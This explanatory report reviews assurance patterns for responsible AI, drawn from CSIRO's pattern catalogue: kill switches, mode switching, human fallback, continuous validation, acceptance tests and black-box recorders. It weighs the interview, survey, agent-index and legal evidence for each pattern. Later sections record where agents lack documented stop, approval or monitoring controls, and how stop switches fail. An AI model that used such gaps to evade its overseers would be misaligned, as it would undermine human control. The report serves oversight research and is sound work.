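# Assurance patterns for responsible AI: kill switches, human fallback, continuous validation and ethical acceptance tests

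## From ethical principles to assurance patterns

Assurance patterns for responsible AI are designs and procedures that keep an AI system within stated ethical requirements and give other people evidence that it meets them. In engineering, a pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring design problem, documented with its context, benefits, drawbacks and known uses. Examples of assurance patterns include a switch that turns the system off and a fairness test that it must pass before release. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, assembled a catalogue of these patterns from interviews and published literature because ethical principles alone gave engineers too little practical guidance.

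### What eight principles leave undecided

Australia's own principles show the difficulty. According to *Operationalizing Responsible AI at Scale*, CSIRO's digital arm worked with the government on the research behind them in 2019. The government published the result that November. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019) lists eight:

- Human, societal and environmental wellbeing: AI systems should benefit people, society and the environment.
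- Human-centred values: they should respect human rights, diversity and personal autonomy.
- Fairness: they should be inclusive and accessible, and should not discriminate unfairly.
- Privacy protection and security: they should uphold privacy rights and keep data secure.
- Reliability and safety: they should work reliably for their intended purpose.
- Transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when AI is dealing with them or significantly affecting them.
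- Contestability: people whom a system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge it.
- Accountability: the people responsible for each phase of a system should be identifiable and answerable for its outcomes, and human oversight should be possible.

The principles were voluntary. Digital Watch's *Australia releases AI ethics principles* reported that National Australia Bank, Commonwealth Bank, Telstra, Microsoft and Flamingo AI had signed up to test them.

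Suppose a team of engineers has to apply the fifth principle to a tool they are building for a hospital. The tool reads each patient's vital signs and laboratory results and flags those at risk of deterioration, a sudden worsening that needs urgent care. In this invented example, the hospital has 1,000 patients in one month, of whom 50 deteriorate. The tool flags 120 patients, including 40 of those 50, so it misses 10 and its recall (the share of deteriorating patients it flags) is 80%. The other 80 flags are false alarms, so its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is one third.

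The tool is right about 910 patients out of 1,000, an accuracy of 91%. A tool that never flagged anybody would be right about 950 and score 95%, so accuracy is a poor measure of reliability here. The principle doesn't specify which measure to use instead, what the pass mark is, whether the tool has to meet it on every ward, who checks the tool after release, or what staff should do when it falls short. In its longer explanation, the department adds that systems should be reliable, accurate and reproducible "as appropriate", which leaves these decisions to the engineers.

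Vague ethical principles have some advantages. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) grants that they leave room for interpretation in each context and don't go out of date with each new technology. A hospital and a bank, for example, could hardly use the same pass mark. But somebody has to interpret the principles, and the paper argues that without further guidance, practitioners have "nothing much beyond truisms". *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) adds that the principles seem to address end users and affected people more than developers. Gradient Institute's *New guidance to help businesses implement responsible AI* likewise describes high-level frameworks as important for setting an organisation's intent but often of little direct help to people who build or oversee systems.

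Technical research filled only part of the gap. Privacy and fairness are suited to mathematical definition, so researchers produced many methods for them, but most of these methods address only the model. Contestability has no such formula and requires a form, a deadline and a person with the authority to change the decision.

To turn ethical principles into something engineers can build, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, first sort the principles into two groups. Privacy, safety, fairness and human values resemble the qualities that engineers already specify for software, such as security, because they describe how well the system must do its work. Transparency, human control and accountability become functions the system must perform, such as giving an explanation or accepting a challenge to a decision. Each requirement then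 needs acceptance criteria so that a person or a program can check whether it is met. For the hospital tool, "be reliable" might become "catch at least 75% of deteriorating patients, on every ward, in every quarter".

In their catalogue, Lu and colleagues make this a strict rule. If nobody can determine whether the system meets an ethical requirement, the team should revise or remove the requirement. This keeps empty promises out of the specification. But they also concede that human-centred values are hard to validate with numbers, so a team that removes whatever it can't measure may end up with a well-tested system and no requirement about dignity. Revising the requirement, perhaps into a procedure such as regular consultation with patients, seems safer than removing it.

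Six years after Australia published its principles, the gap between principle and procedure was still easy to find. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) surveyed 418 people who shape AI strategy in organisations with at least 20 employees. Of these, 46% said their organisation had the principles in place. About four in five agreed that they had a timely process for people to challenge their AI systems, but only 36% had developed a formal process for challenging AI-driven decisions. Informal arrangements may explain some of that difference, though probably not most of it. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) gives a wider gap as a 2025 finding, with 78% agreeing with ethical statements and 29% acting on them. Western Independent's *AI accountability in business* (2024) had already reported the same figures from the 2024 survey,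 so they are better read as a 2024 result.

That guidance moves from principles towards procedures. It sets out six practices, and the government now presents it as the successor to both the eight principles and a 2024 voluntary safety standard. It tells organisations to define acceptance criteria before deployment, though each organisation chooses its own pass marks. It also tells them to decide in advance what would justify shutting a system down and who would oversee the shutdown, and to keep alternative ways of performing critical functions.

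### Systems, outcomes and trust

Those practices concern the whole AI system, which consists of the model, the ordinary software around it, and the people who operate it. In the hospital, the model produces a risk score, other software turns the score into a flag on a screen, and a nurse sees the flag and either acts on it or doesn't. Even with an excellent model, the system can be dangerous if the flag appears on a screen that nobody watches at night.

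This is also why engineers need to separate outputs from outcomes. An output is what the model returns, and an outcome is what then happens to people because of it. Recall and precision measure outputs. Suppose that nurses reach 30 of the 40 correctly flagged patients in time, but would have spotted 24 of those 30 on their ordinary rounds anyway. The tool has then brought timely help to 6 extra patients, far fewer than one might expect from its 80% recall, and even those 6 are healthier for it only if the earlier treatment works. Outputs and outcomes are easy to confuse. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) defines outcomes as the consequences of a system's decisions and behaviour, but gives the path that a navigation system suggests as an example. By that definition, the path is an output, and the outcome is whether the passengers arrive safely.

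People similarly confuse trust with trustworthiness. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, define trustworthiness as a system's ability to meet ethical principles, and trust as the user's subjective estimate of that ability. Users can therefore trust a system more or less than it merits. Nurses who have chased too many false alarms may start to ignore the flags, including correct ones, while those who think too highly of the tool may stop checking unflagged patients, 10 of whom deteriorate every month.

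The 2021 paper labels each pattern as supporting either trustworthiness or trust. Risk assessment and continuous validation are labelled as supporting trustworthiness, while explainable interfaces and recorders are labelled as supporting trust. The labels matter for judging evidence because a pattern that raises trust without improving trustworthiness could make people less careful around a system that is no safer.

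### Seven patterns on a time line

The seven patterns act at different points in a system's life.

| When | Pattern | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Dynamic risk assessment | People work out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, and revise their answer during operation. |
| Before release | Ethical acceptance test | The system must reach a pass mark, agreed before release, on a requirement drawn from an ethical principle. |
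| During operation | Mode switching | An operator or a rule moves the AI component between deciding by itself, only suggesting, and being off. |
| During operation | Explainable interface | The screen shows users the reasons for an output and the limits of the system. |
| During operation | Continuous validation | Software or staff repeatedly check the deployed system's results against its requirements, with alerts when they slip. |
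| During operation | Kill switch | One action halts the AI component or the whole system at once, whatever it is doing. |
| After a failure | Black-box recorder | A tamper-resistant log of inputs, decisions and effects gives investigators and auditors something to examine. |

The time line is slightly simplified. Risk assessment starts before release but is of limited use if it stops there, and a black box recorder has to be running before a failure to be useful. (The name comes from aircraft flight recorders and is unrelated to "black box" in the sense of a system whose inner workings nobody can inspect.) Recorders naturally complement audits, in which insiders or outsiders evaluate whether a system meets a set of requirements. In *Responsible-AI-by-Design*, Lu and colleagues call for audits at regular intervals and after major failures and near misses.

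The patterns also depend on one another. Continuous validation checks the tool against a requirement, which the hospital would have set in the acceptance test. If recall on one ward drops from 80% to 60%, the alert is useful only if somebody can respond, for instance by switching the tool from automatically paging the emergency team to suggesting that a nurse check the patient. If the tool begins to flag patients at random, the kill switch is the better choice. Lu and colleagues treat the kill switch as a special kind of mode switching, but it deserves separate treatment because it has no intermediate setting and because halting a system can itself cause harm.

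Designers also have to decide what happens after the AI is switched off. Human fallback means that a decision or control passes to a person when the AI is unsure, fails or is off. In the hospital, nurses would go back to finding deteriorating patients by their own observation, which works only if there are enough nurses and they have kept the skill. Reversal instead restores the state before an AI decision. Staff can reverse a mistaken bed transfer, but not six hours in which nobody looked at a patient. The CSIRO catalogue calls reversal "fallback", which can cause confusion.

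### Four claims and the evidence for them

People who write that a safeguard "exists" may mean any of four things. The weakest claim is that a catalogue, guideline or law recommends it. The second is that a product provides it, as when the hospital tool has an off switch. The third is that people use it, so that staff know where the switch is and press it when they should. The strongest is that it is effective, meaning that patients come to less harm than they would without it. None of these claims guarantees the next, since a switch can go unused for years, or staff can press it promptly but still too late to prevent harm.

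Different kinds of evidence bear on different claims.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Interview or questionnaire | What practitioners recommend, and what they report doing | Whether they do it |
| Document survey | What laws require and what makers say their products provide | Whether anybody uses it |
| Pre-release trial | Whether a system or safeguard meets a requirement under test conditions | Performance after release, and the outcomes |
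| Controlled experiment | Whether a safeguard causes better decisions or less harm in the setting tested | Whether busy professionals would respond the same way |
| Usage log | How often people use a safeguard, and when | Whether using it prevented anything |
| Field study | Use and outcomes in a real workplace | The cause of a change, unless there is a sound comparison |
| Incident record | How a safeguard worked or failed in a particular case | How often it works |
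| Audit | Whether a safeguard is present, and whether staff follow the procedure | Anything the auditor had no access to, and often the effect on harm |

Questionnaires need particular caution because they record what people believe about their own organisation. In the 2025 index, 58% of respondents gave their organisation at least 8 out of 10 for having effective means of human control or intervention. Fifth Quadrant reports a 35-point gap between this figure and the 23% who had put specific oversight measures in place for self-learning or autonomous systems. That comparison is a bit harsh, since not every organisation runs such a system. The closer match is the 37% who had set up a way for people to intervene in AI decisions, which still leaves a gap of 21 points. The 37% is also self-reported, and it doesn't measure how often anyone intervened.

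Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* summarises a later self-assessment by nearly 250 organisations. The self-assessment has the same limits, and its sample is less random because organisations chose to take part, but the pattern in its results is still informative. About 53% had engaged their leaders on responsible AI, but 20% had robust processes for detecting drift (changes in the data, or in what they mean, that make a deployed model less accurate or less fair) and other emerging problems, and 17% had oversight measures suited to self-learning or autonomous systems. If respondents overstated their practices, the true figures for working safeguards are even lower.

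Effectiveness is the hardest claim to support because it always involves comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If 12 patients die in the month after the hospital installs its tool and 15 died the month before, the tool may have saved three lives, or the earlier month may have fallen in the flu season. Hospitals can improve the comparison by introducing the tool on some wards before others, ideally in random order. Incident records describe single events in detail but lack a denominator. Ten reports of a kill switch failing would be alarming if staff had pressed it 12 times, but much less so if they had pressed it 10,000 times.

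## Interviews and literature reviews: where the patterns came from

Somebody has recommended each of the seven patterns, but that is the weakest of the four claims. A recommendation's value depends on the experience behind it. CSIRO's researchers drew mainly on interviews with their own colleagues about ethics in AI projects, held in early 2021, and on a 2022 search of papers and company websites for solutions. Some of the resulting patterns describe what engineers were already doing, while others describe what engineers wanted or what the researchers concluded they needed.

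### Twenty-one interviews in one agency

Three interviewers spoke with 21 CSIRO scientists and engineers between February and April 2021. Sanderson and colleagues found the first participants through a call within the agency and the rest through suggestions from earlier participants. They stopped when further interviews no longer seemed to bring new perspectives, which qualitative researchers call saturation. The interviews lasted 22 to 59 minutes, with a median of 37.

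Twelve participants led a team or a larger group, and most of the rest were research scientists. Ten worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five on land and water. Their projects included clinical risk prediction, genomics and drones, often for outside clients. Few participants seem to have operated a finished system day to day.

Each participant received a summary of Australia's eight principles beforehand and chose the three or four most relevant to their work. The interviewers then asked how each principle had come up, how the participant had dealt with it, and which tools or processes would help. Because the last question was about what would help, the transcripts mix accounts of practice with ideas for improving it.

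Sanderson, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Implementing Responsible AI*, describe two methods of coding the transcripts. In codebook thematic analysis, researchers start from fixed themes, here the eight principles, and attach passages to them. In open card sorting, they group similar passages first and name the groups afterwards. The interviewers coded independently, checked one another's results and merged them. The principles came up this often:

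| Principle | Interviews (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Reliability and safety | 19 |
| Transparency and explainability | 18 |
| Privacy protection and security | 17 |
| Accountability | 13 |
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | 11 |
| Fairness | 10 |
| Contestability | 8 |
| Human-centred values | 3 |

The counts add up to 99, or nearly five principles per interview. They show which subjects came up in about 37 minutes of talk, so they are a poor guide to what matters most. Human-centred values came up mainly in discussion of projects that CSIRO created with Indigenous groups, and one participant said that values are often implicit. For example, an engineer could easily build an off switch for safety reasons and never mention human autonomy.

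Lu and colleagues drew four main findings from the interviews. Teams often assessed ethical risk once, at one step of development, and then forgot about it, although a system that keeps learning can acquire new risks. They left ethical requirements out or stated them as broad objectives that nobody could verify. They gave little thought to the design of the system as a whole. They strongly wanted to monitor systems after release but had little guidance on how. A project to forecast the yield of a grass species illustrates the problem with requirements. The participant who described it felt good about the environmental benefit, but that feeling gave no criterion for testing the software.

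### How the interviews became patterns

Practitioners reported three of the seven patterns, in some form, from their own work: overriding the AI, keeping logs, and showing users the reasons for an output. The other four have weaker support, and acceptance tests have almost no basis in the interviews.

The clearest example is of override. It comes from P18 (the published accounts identify participants by number), who had worked on a clinical system that flagged high-risk patients for further review. A defined procedure let clinicians add patients the system had not flagged. Sanderson and colleagues cite this procedure when they discuss whether users should make the final judgement, which might involve letting them disable the AI or move it from deciding to suggesting. P18's clinicians did neither; they added missed patients to the list while the model kept running. The example therefore supports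 overriding single outputs, and changing the model's mode or switching it off when it goes wrong is an extension of it.

P15 wanted users to be able to override the system, saying that people find it hard to trust one that doesn't let them disagree. P15 also saw value in recording what the system suggested, what users did instead, and how it turned out. Such a record would be useful because it could show whether people improve on the AI when they overrule it. The published accounts contain no such data.

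The nearest thing to a kill switch is a remark about drones, and it is more a warning than a recommendation. As P12, an engineer, described the rules, a drone that can follow a target by itself still needs a remote pilot who monitors it and can disengage that mode at any time. P12 then asked what happens if the pilot "flicks the [disable] switch and the system doesn't react". A failed communications link would cause this. A drone whose switch works over a link therefore also needs a safe state that it can reach without the link, for example by landing itself.

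The continuous validation pattern is based on what interviewees said they wanted. P7 thought it was up to developers to supply technology that makes measurement acceptable and lets people prove compliance. P18 said that a model built on ten-year-old data should at least be recalibrated on new data, and P12 doubted that anyone ever has a complete assessment of a system that changes over time. These are good reasons to monitor a system, but none of the three described a monitoring system in operation.

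The dynamic risk assessment pattern came from a gap the researchers found. P10's team had completed a lengthy privacy impact assessment and built privacy controls as a result. Sanderson and colleagues describe such assessments as generally "do-once-and-forget". P10's quotes don't show whether the team revisited its assessment, so readers have to rely on the researchers' judgement of the full transcripts. P16 gave a reason to repeat assessments, saying that designers can foresee only some of the ways a system might fail.

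The case for black-box recorders is stronger because logging was already existing practice. P12 reported that autonomous systems logged and time-stamped the data they collected, so that the team could respond if accused of collecting data where it wasn't allowed to. P17's team kept earlier versions of its software in Bitbucket, an ordinary code-management service. P2 went further and recommended an immutable log, so that nobody could tamper with the evidence after a failure.

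Interviewees also described some practical experience with explainable interfaces. P18 recalled that stakeholders at a first meeting wanted to see the interface and a few patients' risk profiles, and that nobody asked how well the algorithm predicted. P18's team had sometimes chosen an explainable model over one that performed slightly better, and P19 described a system that let users trace a suggestion back to the patient's record. P11, however, thought explanations were useful only until people know that the system works, and P2 pointed out that passengers rely on aircraft without understanding them. Even the supporters spoke more about winning people over than about helping them catch errors, which is harder to show.

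The interviews are not evidence that engineers were using ethical acceptance tests. Sanderson and colleagues group their findings under a high-level view, requirements, design and implementation, and deployment and operation, with no category for testing. The longer account of the interviews does cover testing, under accountability. P17 evaluated systems on unseen data that people had labelled, and P18 mentioned developing test data with the client. Both are ordinary ways to measure a model's accuracy, and neither participant mentioned a pass mark for fairness, privacy or any other ethical requirement. The pattern may still be a good idea, but it must come from the researchers' synthesis of the literature and of existing software practice, where customers and developers commonly agree on acceptance tests.

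### The pattern template

To turn this material into guidance, the researchers wrote each pattern in a fixed format. To the usual fields of a software pattern, CSIRO added the people who would apply it, the people it affects and the ethical principles it serves. CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher* is a typical entry:

| Field | Entry, in brief |
|---|---|
| Type and objective | A product feature that should increase both trustworthiness and trust |
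| Target users | Software architects and developers |
| People affected | Operators, and people who use the AI at work or for themselves |
| Principles | Human-centred values, privacy and security, contestability |
| Context | AI systems should support human autonomy |
| Problem | How to let users turn the AI component on and off efficiently |
| Solution | A switch that leaves the decision to the user or operator at run time |
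| Benefits | More trust; users can turn the AI off or override its decisions |
| Drawbacks | Results depend heavily on the non-AI components; repeated switching may disrupt a real-time system |
| Related patterns | Five, including a simulation that warns users of a predicted risk so that they can switch the AI off |
| Known uses | Tesla Autopilot, Waymo's cars with safety drivers, a Baidu minibus |

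Unlike a principle, the format lets an engineer look up a problem, find a candidate solution and see at least some of its drawbacks before building it. The drawbacks field is especially useful because people who promote a safeguard seldom mention its flaws.

But besides a kill switch, the solution field includes an expert who approves or overrides decisions, reversal of a decision after the system has carried it out, a guard that lets the AI run only under predefined conditions, and a channel for complaints. Two companies could both claim to have adopted the pattern and share almost none of these mechanisms. In the full 2021 paper, Lu and colleagues listed an "AI mode switcher" and a "decision mode switcher" separately, presumably one for turning the AI off and one for reducing it to suggestions. By 2022, *Responsible-AI-by-Design* listed a single mode switcher that included the kill switch,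 override and reversal. The conference proceedings version of the 2021 study is only two pages long, and its abstract calls the patterns a "preliminary list".

The list of drawbacks is also incomplete. It omits the problem P12 raised in CSIRO's own interviews, a switch that doesn't work when the pilot needs it. It also omits the possibility that the person who takes over is distracted or out of practice. The entry doesn't include reliability and safety among its principles, even though CSIRO describes the switch as a way to stop the AI's negative effects at once, so somebody who searched the catalogue for safety patterns could miss the entry.

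### The catalogue and its known uses

The later catalogue draws mostly on literature. Lu and colleagues carried out a multivocal review, which covers academic papers and "grey" literature, such as the websites of companies and governments. They searched five academic sources and the first ten pages of Google results for material up to the end of July 2022, using synonyms of "AI", "responsible" and "solution". They also followed the references in top-cited papers, taking one from each academic source, where one existed, for responsible AI in general and for each of the eight principles. The review included 205 academic and 69 grey items. The grey count is lower than the number of tools because the researchers grouped solutions by company, so the 13 they found on Microsoft's website, for instance, counted as one item.

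The researchers asked, "What RAI solutions can be identified?", where RAI stands for responsible AI. To qualify, an item had to present a solution or a tool, but the published criteria did not require evidence that it worked. The researchers also excluded papers that dealt only with algorithms. That was reasonable for a catalogue about whole systems, but those papers probably contain many of the measured results. The review can show that people have proposed a solution and perhaps built it. It can't rank solutions by effectiveness, and its use of 274 items doesn't mean that the catalogue's contents were tested 274 times.

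By early 2023 the catalogue held 63 patterns: 24 for governance, 17 for the development process and 22 for the product. Mode switching, continuous validation and the black-box recorder are product patterns, while ethical acceptance tests and explainable interfaces are process patterns. Risk assessment appears twice, as a governance pattern for organisations and as a "dynamic" process pattern for systems in operation.

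In each entry, the known uses look most like evidence. Lu and colleagues found them while extracting data from the literature and through additional manual searches. For mode switching, they cite Tesla's driver-assistance features, which drivers can turn on and off, Waymo's cars, which safety drivers can override, and a Baidu minibus, which an attendant can return to manual control by braking. These examples show that manufacturers provided the feature. Evidence of how often people used it, and whether they did so in time, has to come from the later field records of automated driving. The template also has no field for known failures, so a company that tried the pattern and abandoned it would probably not appear in the catalogue.

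For other patterns the known uses are weaker still. CSIRO's *RAI Acceptance Testing* lists three pieces of research, one on faults in robots and two on methods of testing models for discrimination. None shows a customer and a developer agreeing on an ethical pass mark before release, which is the pattern's central idea. This fits the interviews, where no such tests came up.

CSIRO's *Continuous RAI Validator* shows a different mismatch. The entry calls for checking outcomes, including whether people receive the intended benefits. Its known uses include an Amazon tool that monitors models for bias drift; Qualdo, which monitors data quality and model drift; and Microsoft's Azure Monitor, a general monitoring service. These tools are useful, but a hospital could install all of them and still not know whether its patients were better off, because they mostly monitor data and outputs, which are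 much easier to measure than outcomes.

### The catalogue applied to a chatbot

Lu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services*, tried the catalogue on a realistic case. The team came from CSIRO, the bank Westpac and the software company Atlassian. They divided the process of building a chatbot with IBM's Watson Assistant into six stages, listed the ethical risks at each stage and matched patterns to them.

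At the planning stage, a risk assessment would check whether the chatbot's purpose is unethical or its name offensive. Stakeholders would also write "user stories", short statements of what a particular kind of user wants. In the paper's example, an Indigenous customer wants answers in both English and an Indigenous language. The team turns this into a requirement that every response must come with multiple language options, including an Indigenous one. A tester can check that, which makes it a good example of moving from a principle to a requirement. (It still leaves out which Indigenous language, and whether the translation has to be any good.)

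During design, a diverse team of subject experts would write the chatbot's answers, and the interface would tell users that AI generates the responses. Before release, experts would run acceptance tests against the ethical requirements. The bank could first offer the chatbot to a small group of customers. Once it was live, a black-box recorder would keep the conversations, perhaps in a ledger that nobody can alter, and experts or auditors would review some or all of them.

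Watson Assistant can learn from customers' choices and recommend new topics for the chatbot to handle. Lu and colleagues, surprisingly, apply the mode switcher to the configurations that the machine-learning algorithms suggest, and require a developer to approve each one before release. This sensibly keeps a human in the loop, but it governs changes to the chatbot and provides no way to stop a live one that has begun giving customers harmful advice. They say the conversation design should consider escalation to a human agent, but assign no pattern to it. They also leave the continuous validator off their list for the monitoring stage, even though staff would measure the chatbot's performance continuously.

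Lu and colleagues conclude that the case demonstrates the catalogue's usefulness. It does show that people who know the catalogue well can find a pattern for nearly every risk they list. Working through the stages also led them to add blind testing and k-fold cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly test a model on parts of the data that they held back from training. Both are testing methods, which suggests that the catalogue had previously contained rather few. But in terms of the four claims, the paper is a detailed recommendation, because it reports no effect on customers. It contains no comparison with a chatbot built without the patterns, no count of errors or complaints, and no estimate of the cost.

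### Whether the findings hold elsewhere

Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that interviews in one organisation may not represent AI developers in general, and that volunteers may differ from colleagues who didn't come forward. They respond that the participants had varied roles and expertise, worked in many research areas and served both internal and external customers, and they report that the interviews reached saturation. They therefore think the study can be relevant to many researchers and development teams.

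The reply is only partly convincing. Variety within CSIRO guards against the quirks of one team but not those of a public research agency, and saturation means only that CSIRO's staff had stopped saying new things. The main difficulty is that so many participants handed their systems over to somebody else. P8 had seen a client ignore a system's recommendations and decide by other criteria. P11 said that developers can't control whether a system still works in ten years. Kill switches, fallback and monitoring are all used in operation, so the people who run the systems are best placed to talk about them. The interviews also predate agents built on language models, which people supervise rather differently.

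*Responsible AI in the Software Industry* (De Morais Leça, Bento and de Souza Santos, 2024), a later study of 25 practitioners on four AI projects at a large South American software company, found a gap between principles and everyday practice. The causes included unrepresentative data, homogeneous teams and tight budgets. Practitioners often talked about fairness, yet one said that the team had never had a stage for finding out whether its model was biased and relied on assessments of the model's general behaviour. This is fairly direct testimony that the team lacked an ethical acceptance test.

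The same study shows why counts of principles can mislead. Its participants never directly mentioned privacy or security, which came up in 17 of CSIRO's 21 interviews. The company had clients in finance and government, so it probably did have privacy concerns. They may not have come up because the interviewers asked about bias and discrimination but never directly about responsible-AI principles, whereas CSIRO's participants had a list that included privacy. The paper also describes its data inconsistently. It reports 22 recorded interviews of at least 23 minutes each, which would take more than eight hours, but gives a total of under five.

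Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, interviewed seven practitioners, collected 51 survey responses and discussed the results with four industry experts. They too conclude that organisations fail to build ethical decisions into everyday engineering, though their survey results are milder. Most respondents rated their organisation's decision-making on responsible AI positively, and the most common rating for the effectiveness of its methods was 3 out of 5. But about 30% never worked with experts from fields such as ethics or law on AI projects, and fewer than 4% always did. The researchers recruited respondents through personal contacts and online forums, and only a minority worked in AI, so the percentages are weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

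The experts Rani and colleagues consulted agreed that monitoring is beneficial after release, but one said it depends on whether the organisation can pay for it, and another said it depends on the type of project. Practitioners also mentioned that privacy rules can make monitoring difficult. Four years after P7's remark, people still wanted continuous validation and were more specific about what might prevent it.

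All three groups of researchers therefore find a gap between principle and practice, though they asked different questions of small, non-random samples. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), which draws on a larger literature of 161 empirical studies from six years, also finds persistent challenges alongside meaningful progress. Some researchers doubt that "gap" is the right word. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), an interview study in a small specialised field, presents responsible AI as a practice that depends on the situation. The clinical procedure that P18 described may fit this view better, since the clinicians had a working safeguard whether or not anyone had derived it from a principle.

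There is less evidence of what developers do than of what they tell interviewers. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine-learning systems, cites an analysis of 53,925 open-source repositories, which found that developers had adopted simple tools for tracking experiments far more widely than tools for detecting drift or validating a model after release. The review also finds that teams log little of the information an auditor would need to reconstruct a system's ethical behaviour. Open-source code is an imperfect sample because many repositories never become products, and companies may buy monitoring from vendors, little of which would appear in public code. Even so, the result agrees with what CSIRO's participants said in 2021, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own employer.

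## Product documents and laws: which safeguards are provided or required

The known uses in CSIRO's catalogue show that some company once provided a safeguard. To learn how common a safeguard is, researchers have to check many products for it. In 2026 two groups did this for agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and act through tools with limited supervision. Both found that most agents can be stopped in some way, but that approval and monitoring are less consistently provided. A third survey, of laws and other rules, found that few require a way to stop the system.

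### What the makers of agents document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The index started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that were open to the public, could do most of a task independently, and had either a large audience or a major company behind them. Twelve of the agents are chat products, five operate a web browser or a whole device, and thirteen are platforms on which companies build agents for their own workflows.

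The researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, or 1,350 in total. Each annotator handled particular fields across all the agents, and a second person checked every entry. The team used public documents, demonstrations and the products' own interfaces, and ran no experiments. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments for only four agents.

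Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way for users to pause or stop them. Four run autonomously with no documented way to do this: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. The other six fall into neither group, so they can't be counted as lacking a stop.

On some of the enterprise platforms, the only documented way to stop one agent is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. Suppose a hospital runs one agent that books appointments, one that orders supplies, and one that has started to send test results to the wrong patients. If staff can only stop all three, they may hesitate, and more results will go to the wrong patients in the meantime.

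Approval rules depend on the kind of agent. Three agents that work through a command line ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, such as editing a file. Four of the five browser agents ask only before high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying. Two of the five, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, give users no easy way to step in once a task has started. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically, for example when a database changes, can run without approval. Breeze is one of the four agents with no documented way to stop them, so a company that runs it without approval depends heavily on the permissions it set beforehand.

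According to the index, 12 of the 30 agents offer no usage monitoring, or only notify users when they reach their usage limit. The index set a low bar for this field. For example, its entry for Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, notes that users can see how much context (the text the model is working from) the agent has used. This helps users manage a session but falls far short of continuous validation. Records of individual runs are somewhat better. Ten agents show detailed traces of their actions and reasoning, and six show summarised reasoning without detailed traces.

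In these counts, "None found" means that the annotators found no public information, while "None" means that they confirmed the feature was absent. A maker with a "None found" entry may have no stop control, or may describe one only in documents for paying customers or in a language other than English and Mandarin. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the index's 240 entries on safety and evaluation. A buyer can fairly treat "None found" as a reason to ask the maker, but not as proof that the feature is absent.

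The opposite error, counting a stop button that doesn't work as a safeguard, is probably more dangerous. Nobody tested the stop buttons for this survey, so a documented one may not work. P12, the drone engineer in CSIRO's interviews, worried about a switch that gets no response, and the index would not distinguish such a switch from a working one.

### What the source code shows

Source code is better evidence than a product page because it contains the mechanism itself. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used code and documentation to rate 30 public repositories of agents written in Python. Each repository was rated on 40 capabilities, with 0 meaning absent, 1 basic, 2 adequate and 3 strong. Three language models rated each repository and had to quote its files to support their ratings. A program checked that the quotes existed, and the median of the three ratings became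 the final score.

Six of the capabilities correspond closely to the assurance patterns:

| Capability | What it requires | Rated 2 or 3 | Rated 0 or 1 | Not assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person can quickly halt the agent, and the ongoing work really stops | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| Runs interruptible | Somebody can pause or stop a run from outside | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| Consequential actions controlled | Actions with real-world effects wait for approval, or have limits that prevent serious harm | 14 | 15 | 1 |
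| Actions recoverable | People can undo or compensate for such actions, or confirm them before they take effect | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| Runs traceable | People can inspect a run's model and tool calls afterwards | 17 | 8 | 5 |
| Runs monitored | Signals let somebody notice unusual behaviour in time to act | 12 | 13 | 5 |

(Recoverability did not apply to three of the repositories.)

Taken at face value, the table suggests that a way to interrupt a run is common, but a full emergency stop is much rarer. The difference matters when an agent has started other programs or handed work to other agents, because these may continue after the original run ends. Developers also appear to keep records for later more often than they provide signals that would help someone intervene in time.

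However, Naik and colleagues caution, with good reason, that their findings describe the rating method, not the quality of the repositories. The judges saw a median of 11 files per repository, while the assessed folders held a median of about 134. When judges left a capability unrated, they usually said that the relevant material was in a file they hadn't seen, so "not assessed" resembles "None found". A new panel that saw the same files assigned the same overall level to 27 of 30 repositories. When the selection of files also changed, the levels matched for only 11 of 22. The method's developers also ran the assessment themselves, revised its rules after seeing results, and used no human raters.

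Some of the 14 agents in the figure for consequential actions may have earned their rating because they can't do anything consequential. Judges had instructions to give a 2 when an agent had nothing that could go wrong in the relevant way. Nobody ran the agents to obtain these ratings, so even a 3 for emergency stop doesn't show that the agent stops.

Seven of the repositories were frameworks, which other developers use to build agents, and six of these fell short of the method's safety requirements. Three of the six did so only because one protection is off by default: approval in LangGraph, a limit on the number of steps in Agno, and isolated code execution in OpenAI's Agents SDK. A safeguard described as "provided" may therefore be on by default or may need a developer to turn it on.

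### Forty sets of rules, seven binding stops

A law could settle such questions by requiring the safeguard. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to make stopping possible. Only the first three in this table reach an AI system in operation:

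| Instrument | Who can or must act | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider builds in a stop, and the organisation using the system suspends use if it presents a risk | The running system |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of a central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
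| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers and providers respond to serious incidents, and agencies can require suspension or recall | The running system, or its presence on the market |
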